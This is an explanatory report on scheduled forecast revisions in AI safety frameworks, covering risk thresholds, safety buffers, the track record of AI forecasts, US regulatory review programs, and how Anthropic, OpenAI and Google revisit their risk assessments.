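# Scheduled forecast revisions in AI governance commitments

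## What a scheduled forecast revision is

A scheduled forecast revision is a new version of a forecast that its maker has promised to publish on a set date, whether or not anything has changed by then. In AI governance, the forecasts concern when AI models will be able to do something dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. Companies plan safeguards and lawmakers write rules around these forecasts. AI progresses fast enough that a forecast can be badly out of date within months, and often nobody has said when the next one is due.

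Many of these forecasts appear in a *safety framework*, a developer's published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have built on these policies.

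### How a safety framework works

The core of a framework is a conditional promise. The developer names a *risk threshold*, a level of capability or risk that calls for stronger safeguards, and tests its models for signs of reaching it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer puts the safeguards in place or, if it cannot, holds the model back. This arrangement is usually called an "if-then commitment", including in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

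The thresholds are mostly descriptions in words. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, has three risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the second tier when it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the third when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without a human. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests with preset pass marks, then looks at further evidence such as attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous capability. It is often unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed one only because it could not rule this out, and in 2025 several developers either announced early warnings or said they could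 not rule out a crossing.

Safeguards come in two broad kinds, which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls security mitigations and deployment mitigations. Security mitigations protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Deployment mitigations limit what people can do with the model once it is in use. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and closing the accounts of people who abuse it.

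A model that has crossed a threshold is therefore not banned for good. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two tests. The developer first asks whether the model could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards. If it could, the developer asks whether those safeguards would make the model safe enough to release or train further.

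Not every company makes the whole promise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe deployment safeguards, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* follows a similar sequence. It is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, stresses that companies under the code must define their risk tiers before they need them, so that they cannot loosen their standards when a release is at stake.

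### The forecast inside the framework

Developers have to make predictions because they test at intervals and because safeguards have a *lead time*, the time needed to put them in place once the developer has decided to do so. If developers could test all the time and build safeguards overnight, they could just measure, compare the result with the threshold, and act. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that AI developers cannot rely on learning from a long run of accidents, which is how older industries became safe. They have to prepare for capabilities that do not exist yet.

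Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) shows how a forecast can become part of a commitment. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in *effective compute* (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that follows a model's main training run. Because a model could cross a threshold between two rounds of testing, the company planned to make its warning tests go off early. This would leave a *safety buffer*, a margin between a model's measured capability and the threshold, to cover growth before the next assessment. In the current version, Google sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical levels for the same reason, and may move them or test more often if models improve faster than the buffer allows. Under the European Commission's code, the safety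 margin should also account for improvements after the assessment.

How large should the buffer be? An invented company makes the dependence plain. Suppose it scores its models for some dangerous skill on a scale from 0 to 100 and sets its risk threshold at 80. Scores have been rising by 2 points a month. The company tests every three months, and its safeguards take six months to build. In the worst case a model falls just short of the alert at one test. The company then learns nothing for three months, and needs another six to build the safeguards, while the scores keep rising. So:

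buffer = growth per month × (months between tests + lead time) = 2 × (3 + 6) = 18 points

The alert belongs at 62. The company chooses the months between tests, and it can estimate the lead time from experience. The growth rate is a prediction about the next nine months, and if the prediction is wrong then so is the 62. (Real capabilities do not climb a single scale in a straight line, which only makes the prediction harder to get right.)

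Most frameworks promise something like holding a model back whenever the company is unprepared. The company still needs the forecast, because pausing costs more than starting preparations on time and does nothing about a model that customers are already using.

### From January to July

Now suppose the same company publishes its forecast. In January its best model scores 32. At 2 points a month, a model will reach the threshold of 80 in twenty-four months, so the company announces that the threshold is about two years away and plans to start building safeguards in eighteen months. Then progress doubles to 4 points a month, and by July the best model scores 56. At this rate the remaining 24 points will take six months, so a model will reach the threshold the following January, a year earlier than forecast. How much outsiders know about this in July depends on what the company promised about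 revising its forecast.

Suppose the company promised no revision. Its January announcement is then a *standing prediction*, a forecast with no date set for its revision. Six months later, the announcement is still on the company's website, and a careful reader subtracts those months and concludes that eighteen remain. The company may have checked the forecast and still agree with it, it may not have checked, or it may have found bad news and kept it private. Outsiders can't tell which. Real frameworks contain such predictions. In May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that it aimed to have its framework running by early 2025, which it anticipated "should be well before these risks materialize", and it set no date for revisiting that expectation.

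Suppose instead that the company had committed to a *reforecasting checkpoint* on July 1, a date fixed in advance on which it must remake and publish a named forecast even if nothing has changed. On that date it publishes a forecast that the threshold is about six months away. Since the safeguards take six months to build, a regulator or a customer can ask whether work has begun. Had progress stayed at its old pace, the July forecast would have been eighteen months, and readers would still have learned that the company had checked. If July 1 passes with nothing published, everyone can see that the company missed its date. The new forecast could still be wrong, because the company could misjudge the growth rate a second time.

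A third company policy requires a new assessment after a *trigger*, which is an event or measurement rather than a date. Say the company promises a new forecast as soon as a model scores 62. In July the score is 56, so no new forecast is due. Outsiders who trust the company can infer that no tested model has reached 62, which is more than they would learn from a standing prediction alone, but the only date they have is the one from January. The October test produces a score of 68, which sets off the trigger. By then the threshold is three months away, but the safeguards take six months.

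The trigger in that case was poorly chosen, since the 62 came from the old growth rate. A trigger based on how fast scores rose would have worked better. If the company had promised a new forecast whenever scores rose by more than 10 points between tests, the rise from 32 to 44 would have required one in April, three months before the July checkpoint.

If the company used both, it would keep its July checkpoint and also have to make an *off-cycle revision*, one made between checkpoints because a stated event has occurred. The term is close to the "off-cycle updates" in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). With the speed trigger, outsiders would have an April forecast that put the threshold nine months away and a July forecast that put it six months away. Both put it in the same January, so they could see that the estimate had stopped changing.

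A forecast with revision triggers but no revision dates still counts as a standing prediction in this report. It may go unrevised for a very long time if the triggers are badly chosen, or if only the company can tell whether they have been met.

### Four things that can be revisited

A company that promises to "review its framework every year" may mean any of several things. It can revisit:

- the forecast: when will a model reach the threshold?
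- the measurement: what can the models do today?
- the threshold: how much capability is too much without stronger safeguards?
- the safeguards: what will the company do about it, and do its defenses still work?

A company can easily publish a new measurement without revising its forecast. The invented company could publish its July score of 56 beside its outdated forecast of "two years away". Only a reader who had kept the earlier scores would notice the conflict.

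Moving the threshold also changes the forecast date. If the company raised the threshold from 80 to 92 in July, the expected crossing would move from six months away to nine, even though no model had changed and progress had not slowed. A reader who saw only the new date could easily mistake it for good news about the technology.

Safeguards can need attention even when the model's capabilities stay constant, because attackers find new methods that may weaken a defense, as Stelling and colleagues point out. A change in safeguards can also affect the rest of the framework. If the invented company discovers that its safeguards take nine months to build instead of six, the buffer has to grow from 18 points to 24 even at the old rate of progress, and the alert drops from 62 to 56.

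Most frameworks schedule only some of these four. Google reviews its framework at least once a year and may then update thresholds, tests and safeguards. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months and keeps its goals for safeguards in a separate roadmap. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and its public framework contains no dated forecast of a model reaching the next tier. The European Commission's code requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. Outside the code, a developer can meet every date in its framework without ever redoing a forecast.

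### The question and the possible answers

The question is whether AI laws and company frameworks should set dates for updating and publishing their forecasts, or let one forecast stand until someone chooses to change it. Three fields have long dealt with parts of this problem. Central banks update their economic forecasts on a regular calendar, the bodies that assess electricity grids link forecasts of shortages to equipment that takes years to build, and intelligence agencies have to explain to readers why a judgment has changed.

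A commitment can handle the timing of new forecasts in four main ways. It can rely on fixed dates alone, such as every six months, regardless of what has happened since the last forecast. It can rely on triggers alone, so that a new forecast is required only when something relevant happens. It can combine the two, with dates as a minimum and triggers for events too urgent to wait for the next date. Or it can require neither and leave the timing to the judgment of the company or agency that made the old forecast.

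## Whether to schedule revisions at all

Setting a date for a new forecast makes sense if the old one will probably become inaccurate before then, a new one will probably be better, and the forecaster would not reliably make one unprompted. Published AI forecasts have become inaccurate quickly, though their errors have not always been in the same direction.

### How AI forecasts have aged

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 169 people for forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. Some were experts in those fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They made their last revisions at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* the institute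 checks the forecasts against them. Both groups had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did:

| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
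| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million. So a reader can't correct an old forecast by assuming that technology always arrives earlier than forecast.

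The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) also reported a forecasting error much more relevant to safety frameworks. Most experts had predicted that AI would cross a critical biosecurity threshold in 2030 or later, but it did so in early 2025. A company that had timed its safeguards to those forecasts would have introduced them about five years late.

Forecasts for a single year ahead have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for the end of 2025 with results on five AI benchmarks. The median forecast was about right on two, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, also judges that forecasters for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, but that they underestimated the growth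 of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The comparison with the 2022 tournament is only rough because the questions were different. Still, forecasting one year ahead looks a good deal safer than forecasting three, though the worst benchmark miss was on a dangerous capability.

In 2026 even a year between revisions began to look long. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers that 277 experts gave in August and September 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026 one of the seven, the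 Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI. The forecast was reasonable, since the experts thought this outcome more likely than not, but it became out of date fourteen years before its deadline.

Another LEAP forecast was out of date within weeks. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task (judged by how long a skilled person needs) that the model can complete at a given success rate. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, LEAP asked for the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. As the institute notes in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open. With nearly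 eight months of the year left, that result was already above the public's median forecast and close to the other two.

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts more often than almost anyone, and in both directions. In 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its members, then gave even odds that a "superhuman coder" would arrive by 2030. By December 2025 Lifland gave even odds by early 2032 for a slightly easier milestone, an "automated coder" so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In February 2026 *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) estimated that real progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would move the events set in 2027 to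 between late 2027 and mid-2029.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again, moving Lifland's median to mid-2030 and Daniel Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. Time horizons were growing faster than the group had thought. Kokotajlo now estimated that they doubled every four months rather than every five and a half, and thought the automated coder would need a shorter time horizon than he had previously thought. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates and put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

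Less than three months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the speedup from AI five months ahead of the scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had made the group's earliest forecast, giving even odds that before 2029 an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In November, everyone in the group expected this to happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress. The group published in a hurry and warned readers that the modeling might contain errors.

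### Whether revising a forecast improves it

People who frequently revise their predictions tend to be better forecasters. The best evidence comes from *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), which studied 515 people in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The forecasters gave probabilities on 481 questions about world events and could revise each probability at any time until the question closed. The median question stayed open for 81 days.

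The tournament used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2(1 − *f*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster assigned to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5. The organizers scored each day separately and carried each forecast forward until the forecaster changed it, so ignoring the news worsened a forecaster's score for every day the forecast stayed out of date.

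Atanasov and colleagues measured how often each person revised, how far the probability moved each time, and how often the person simply re-entered the old number. To avoid circular reasoning, they measured these habits on half of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half. An untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36. The table gives the predicted score when one habit changes and the others stay average (lower is better):

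| Habit | Well below average | Well above average |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 forecasts: 0.39 | 2.8 forecasts: 0.33 |
| Size of each revision | 10 points: 0.33 | 31 points: 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the old number | 1%: 0.35 | 37%: 0.37 |

Forecasters who revised often started out no more accurate than the others but improved as a question went on. Those who revised in small steps had mostly made better forecasts to begin with, and so had less to correct. Telling forecasters to take smaller steps would be a mistake, because when the researchers artificially shrank everyone's revisions, the final forecasts got up to 4% worse.

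This evidence doesn't show that scheduling revisions would help, because the forecasters chose when to revise. The frequent revisers also logged in more, clicked on more news stories and knew more about politics. A forecaster who revises on a fixed date may have no new information, unlike one who revises after reading something relevant. The researchers did randomly assign an hour of training, and the trained forecasters became more accurate. They also revised 15% more often, although that difference could be due to chance. But the training covered base rates and combining sources as well as updating, so more frequent revision can account for only part of the improvement, perhaps a sixth and possibly none.

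There are two more reasons for caution. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question instead of two, and among them the link between frequency and accuracy was weaker and could have been due to chance. Each extra revision therefore probably improves accuracy less than the one before. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to fields where big shifts are common, such as drug trials, where the data arrive in a few large batches. AI looks similar, because a developer who finishes a model and runs the tests learns a great deal in a week.

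People who repeated their old number scored slightly worse, which matters because a reforecasting checkpoint applies even when nothing has changed. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 2% chance of happening in any given month, and a question asks whether it will happen within two years. The right answer is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. If six months pass without the event, the forecaster may still believe in the 2%, but only eighteen months remain, so the right answer is now 1 − 0.98¹⁸, or about 30%. Re-entering 38% would be an error even though there has been no news. Most of the tournament's questions had a deadline and ended with nothing happening, so some frequent revisers may have gained just by lowering their numbers as time passed. That can't be the whole explanation, because frequent revisers were also more accurate on the other questions.

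### What a date adds

When a prediction has no scheduled revision, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has reviewed it recently. Setting a date removes that doubt and also gets the revision done. The AI Futures Project is a good test because its members wanted to revise. In April 2026 they tentatively planned an update every quarter. The group said that other publications and changes to the model delayed the second-quarter update, which came out in mid-August as "Q2.5". The next one appeared in November as "Q3.5". The group missed its tentative schedule twice but still published three revisions in just over seven months. Readers could tell the updates were late only because the group had said when to expect them.

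Publishing forecasts frequently does not ensure that earlier ones are revised. LEAP has published repeated surveys, but the one in April and May 2026 was the first to repeat an earlier question, after nine months.

Fixed dates also give forecasters less control over when they release bad news. A company that chooses its own moment can publish a reassuring forecast at once and hold a worrying one until after a product launch. A company that sets the date a year ahead can't know whether the forecast will be reassuring or worrying, though it can still bias the number or bury it deep in a long report.

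Regular forecasts are also easier to learn from than occasional ones. LEAP repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, using a scale from 1 to 10 on which electricity counts as an 8 and agriculture as a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute could rule out a change in participants as the cause of the increases. It could also see that 11% of participants had lowered their forecasts by more than a full point, which can't be seen from the averages.

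The AI Futures Project's forecasts take more care to compare because the milestone in its November announcement differs from the one in April. In August, after discovering that their assumptions differed, the members also agreed that their dates would assume progress as fast as the technology allows. Any series of forecasts is also likely to drift somewhat, even if the forecaster's opinion never changes. The forecaster in the example above would publish 38%, then 30%, then 22% at six-month intervals, which a suspicious reader might take for bias.

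### Scheduled reviews in US regulation

American regulators have much longer experience of promising to review their rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for US programs that review existing rules in light of new knowledge. They counted a program as *planned adaptation* if the government had committed in advance to re-evaluating a policy and had made a systematic effort to gather new facts for the review. Of the 32 reported initiatives they began with, mostly in health, safety and the environment, only five met both conditions.

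McCray and colleagues excluded more than half of the initiatives because they could not confirm that the agency had carried them out, or because the initiatives dealt only with minor matters. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers found no confirmation that any of the six had happened. Other agencies gathered evidence or changed rules, but did not do both. The highway safety agency, for example, produced a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule.

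Air pollution regulation was the most complete success. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the science behind its main air quality standards every five years, a requirement legislators added at the last minute. The agency has often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. Even so, it completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. The reviews also changed which soot and dust particles the agency measured. Its first standard covered all airborne particles. As studies found that smaller particles did more harm, the agency narrowed the standard to particles under 10 micrometers and later added a limit for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that controlling these particles accounts for around two thirds of the measured benefits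 of all US regulation.

The coming reviews also created demand for research. Congress paid for a ten-year program on particles, aimed at the questions the next reviews would have to answer. McCray and colleagues argue that when a decision looks permanent, nobody has much reason to fund a study of whether it was right. This may be the best argument for revision dates in AI governance, where the tests needed for a good forecast often don't exist yet. A company that knows it must forecast biological risk again in January has a reason to commission the experiments the summer before.

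The other four programs were weaker or designed differently. The Food and Drug Administration watched for side effects from approved drugs, but busy doctors had little incentive to report them. Two programs reviewed nutrition standards. The one for people did so about every five years until its core funding ended in 1995, and the one for animals now also has to find sponsors for each review. In air safety, accidents triggered reviews. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) keeps investigators ready to go to any civil aviation accident, and authorities have adopted over 80% of its more than 10,000 recommendations for all kinds of transport.

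### What fixed dates miss, and what they cost

One objection to scheduled revisions is that they can miss important events. A forecast published on May 1, 2026, would have missed METR's new result by a week. The AI Futures Project's November revision came after a surprising estimate, and waiting for a set date would have helped nobody. The objection is right about commitments that contain only dates, but it has little force against those that also include triggers for off-cycle revisions. Triggers only cover events that someone anticipated, while a scheduled revision can still account for those nobody did.

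Reviews can also become routine, with a busy team copying last year's forecast and changing the date. The six unconfirmed review cycles suggest that many promises don't produce even a copied forecast. It helps if outsiders can check. The EPA did its late reviews partly because the law contained a date, which gave its opponents grounds to sue. Requiring teams to rework the forecast, with the new evidence and their reasons, also makes copying harder, and for any question with a deadline, a copied probability will usually be obviously wrong. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because scheduling a review can't ensure that people think hard about it.

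Revisions take paid time from people who can forecast AI capabilities, and those people usually have other work. Agency officials told McCray and colleagues that they could barely afford to write new rules, let alone re-examine old ones. The nutrition reviews stopped keeping to their schedule when the money ran out. But forecasting has become much cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, and that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions. In mid-2025, a team of professional forecasters led a team of AI systems by about 20 points per question in a regular contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. By summer 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found a lead of 0.26 points, far too small to tell from chance.

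Forecasts in a safety framework are less ordinary because they rest on *conditioning assumptions*, things the forecast takes as given, such as the company's plan for its next training run. Alexander lists conditional questions among those that AI forecasters have not yet been shown to handle well. Outside systems also have no access to a company's unpublished test results. Someone inside the company will still have to do part of the job, but they can start by extending the current trend, which takes an afternoon, and leave the experts to spend their time on reasons to depart from it. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. Epoch AI thinks that neglect of existing trends also helps explain the miss on Cybench. Cost is still a good argument against monthly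 checkpoints for every risk, but it is a poor argument against having any checkpoints.

Publishing a stream of new numbers can make forecasts look more exact than they are. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of a LEAP question that had asked panelists to predict what the panel itself would later conclude (the discussion appears under *Introducing LEAP*). Good Judgment, a commercial forecasting firm, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the summary of a later survey had dropped the nuance of the full report. Both complaints concern how an organization described its numbers, and it could make the same mistake with a forecast it published only once. A single old date on a website arguably looks more certain than a series that changes often. The remedy is to publish the spread, so that readers don't plan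 around one date. LEAP's median expert expects artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work) in 2050, if it comes this century, but also gives a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of 2065 or later.

Finally, each review gives a company an occasion to weaken its promises, especially if the new forecast makes them expensive to keep. The EPA's reviews tightened some standards and loosened others, and new evidence sometimes does justify loosening. Scheduling reviews doesn't remove the danger of unjustified weakening, which comes from deciding about the promise in the same sitting as the forecast. In all five of the programs that McCray and colleagues approved of, the people who reassessed the evidence worked separately from those who decided whether to change the rule.

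## What AI companies have promised to revisit

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all revisit parts of their safety frameworks on a schedule. These reviews mostly cover how capable and risky the current models are, and whether the frameworks need changing. None of the three has publicly promised a set date for publishing a new forecast of when its models will reach a risk threshold.

Anthropic has three rows in the table below because it rewrote its policy in 2026 and keeps its goals for safeguards in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap.

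| Document | What the company revisits | How often | What prompts an earlier look | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy version 2.2 (May 2025) | Capabilities of its models; safeguards | Capabilities after six months of accumulated improvements; the stronger safeguards at least once a year | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or a decision by the officer in charge | Informal, up to the next round of tests |
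| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 (July 2026) | Risks of its models, including safeguards | Every three to six months | A significantly more capable or riskier model | None required |
| Anthropic, Frontier Safety Roadmap (as of May 2026) | Goals for safeguards | A target date for each goal | Meeting or changing a goal | Automated research plausible "as soon as early 2027", with no date for revision |
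| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | The framework; reports on its most capable models | The framework every 12 months; a decision every six months on whether to update the reports, with exceptions | Tests before a release | No dates for reaching the next tier |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (2026) | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | At least once a year | Models improving faster than the safety buffer allows | None scheduled |

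### How Anthropic dropped its forecasting step

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, called for tests every three months and a safety buffer. Anthropic was supposed to show that a model's effective compute could grow sixfold without the model crossing the next threshold. That required predicting how fast dangerous skills grow with compute, which Anthropic found it couldn't do with confidence. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk minimal while capabilities rose fairly smoothly, but added that "in the future, quantitative predictions may become necessary."

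Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, after Anthropic finished one round three days late.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, required a full assessment whenever a model became "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic counted the improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure them, so in practice the six months worked much like a fixed date. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could also order an assessment early.

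In a full assessment, Anthropic had to work out how someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe and test the model for the skills needed. It also had to try to get the model's best performance, using the resources a real attacker might have. Finally, it had to forecast how much widely available techniques for improving a model's performance might advance, and how the model would score on the same tasks when the next round of tests began.

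This came fairly close to a reforecasting checkpoint. Roughly every six months, or sooner if compute grew quickly, Anthropic had to make a new forecast. But the forecast extended only to the next round of tests, and the clause did not require Anthropic to publish it. The invented company with a threshold of 80 would have had to estimate in July what its models would score in October, but not the month in which they would reach 80. Anyone who saw the estimate could still have made a decent guess at that month.

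The forecast could also affect decisions. Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold or act as though the model had crossed it. When a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could cap further training at less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

Anthropic removed the forecasting step when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and in the same version dropped its promise to hold models back regardless of what competitors did. It made four smaller updates by July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version, 3.4, as the newest on December 2. That version's closest substitute for the old step is the "Looking forward" part of each report, which covers the company's plans for monitoring and reducing risks. The policy now requires Anthropic to publish more than it did in 2025 but to forecast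 less.

### What Anthropic's reports revisit

Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers Anthropic's released models and any internal models that the company thinks pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For each kind of risk, Anthropic has to give its evidence, describe its safeguards, and discuss whether it has crossed the relevant threshold.

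The reports contain measurements that could serve as a basis for forecasts. One test in the August 2026 report assessed how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to estimate, at least informally, what the next round of tests would show, but version 3.4 has no such requirement.

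Each report describes the situation on a *coverage date*, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July so that staff could write a thorough report without having to include last-minute changes. The August report used the full 30 days, coming out on August 14 and covering the company's models as of July 15. thezvi wrote that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. If Anthropic takes the full six months before the next report, readers will by then be relying on a description that is seven months old.

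Anthropic must publish an analysis sooner in two cases. The first is when it releases a model significantly more capable than those covered by its published risk analyses. The second is when it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models, either from misalignment (the model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or from automated research. It then has 30 days to publish. Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and the 30 days begin only when it reaches its conclusion, so an outsider would struggle to show that an analysis of an internal model was late.

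Anthropic must also review its previous report, but only parts of it. It must describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards, reconsider decisions to start using new models internally, and list any safety goals that it changed or missed. It does not have to check whether it judged its models' capabilities correctly last time, or whether they have improved faster than it expected. A company could therefore meet all these requirements without noticing that its forecasts consistently underestimated the pace of progress.

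The August report contained at least one unwelcome correction. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that, for 11 months, filters meant to catch requests about biological weapons were not running on its contractors' conversations with its models. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. If it had published only one report, readers might still be relying on the February verdict.

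Comparing successive reports takes some care because the thresholds can change between them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists, among other policy changes, new definitions of the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A finding of "not crossed" could therefore mean something slightly different in August than it did in February.

### Who checks the reports

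In the American regulatory programs that McCray and colleagues approved of, one group reassessed the evidence and another decided whether to change the rule. Anthropic separates these jobs less clearly. Its specialists draft the Risk Report and their colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide both whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do with its models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

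Version 3.4 requires a full outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need, or if the Trust asks for a review. Anthropic has also let METR review sections of its reports when neither condition applied.

The reviews have been useful, especially on automated research, where Anthropic's judgment is hardest to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and had asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. On the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible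 that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers can't know about a review that a company has vetoed, so a favorable review published under those terms is weaker evidence than it looks. The later review of automated research had better terms. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered.

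The reviews also took a long time to appear. When version 3.4 requires an outside review, Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. METR's reviews of the August report were not required under that version, and they came out on October 20 and November 5, more than nine and almost twelve weeks after the report. By November 5, Anthropic's next report could fall due in as little as nine days, so the company might have been preparing to replace the August report just as readers got an informed second opinion on the July models.

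About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside firm or group to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. This would reveal a missed report, but the policy limits the check to procedure, so Anthropic could pass even if every report misjudged the risk from its models.

Anthropic has kept to its reporting schedule so far, but it has published only two Risk Reports, one in February 2026 and one on August 14. Counting from February 24, when the policy that introduced the reports took effect, the August report came ten days before the six-month limit. The next is due between November 14, 2026 and February 14, 2027. The policy allows three to six months between reports. A report at either limit would look equally punctual to an outsider, but the longer gap leaves twice as much time for things to change.

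### A forecast with no revision date

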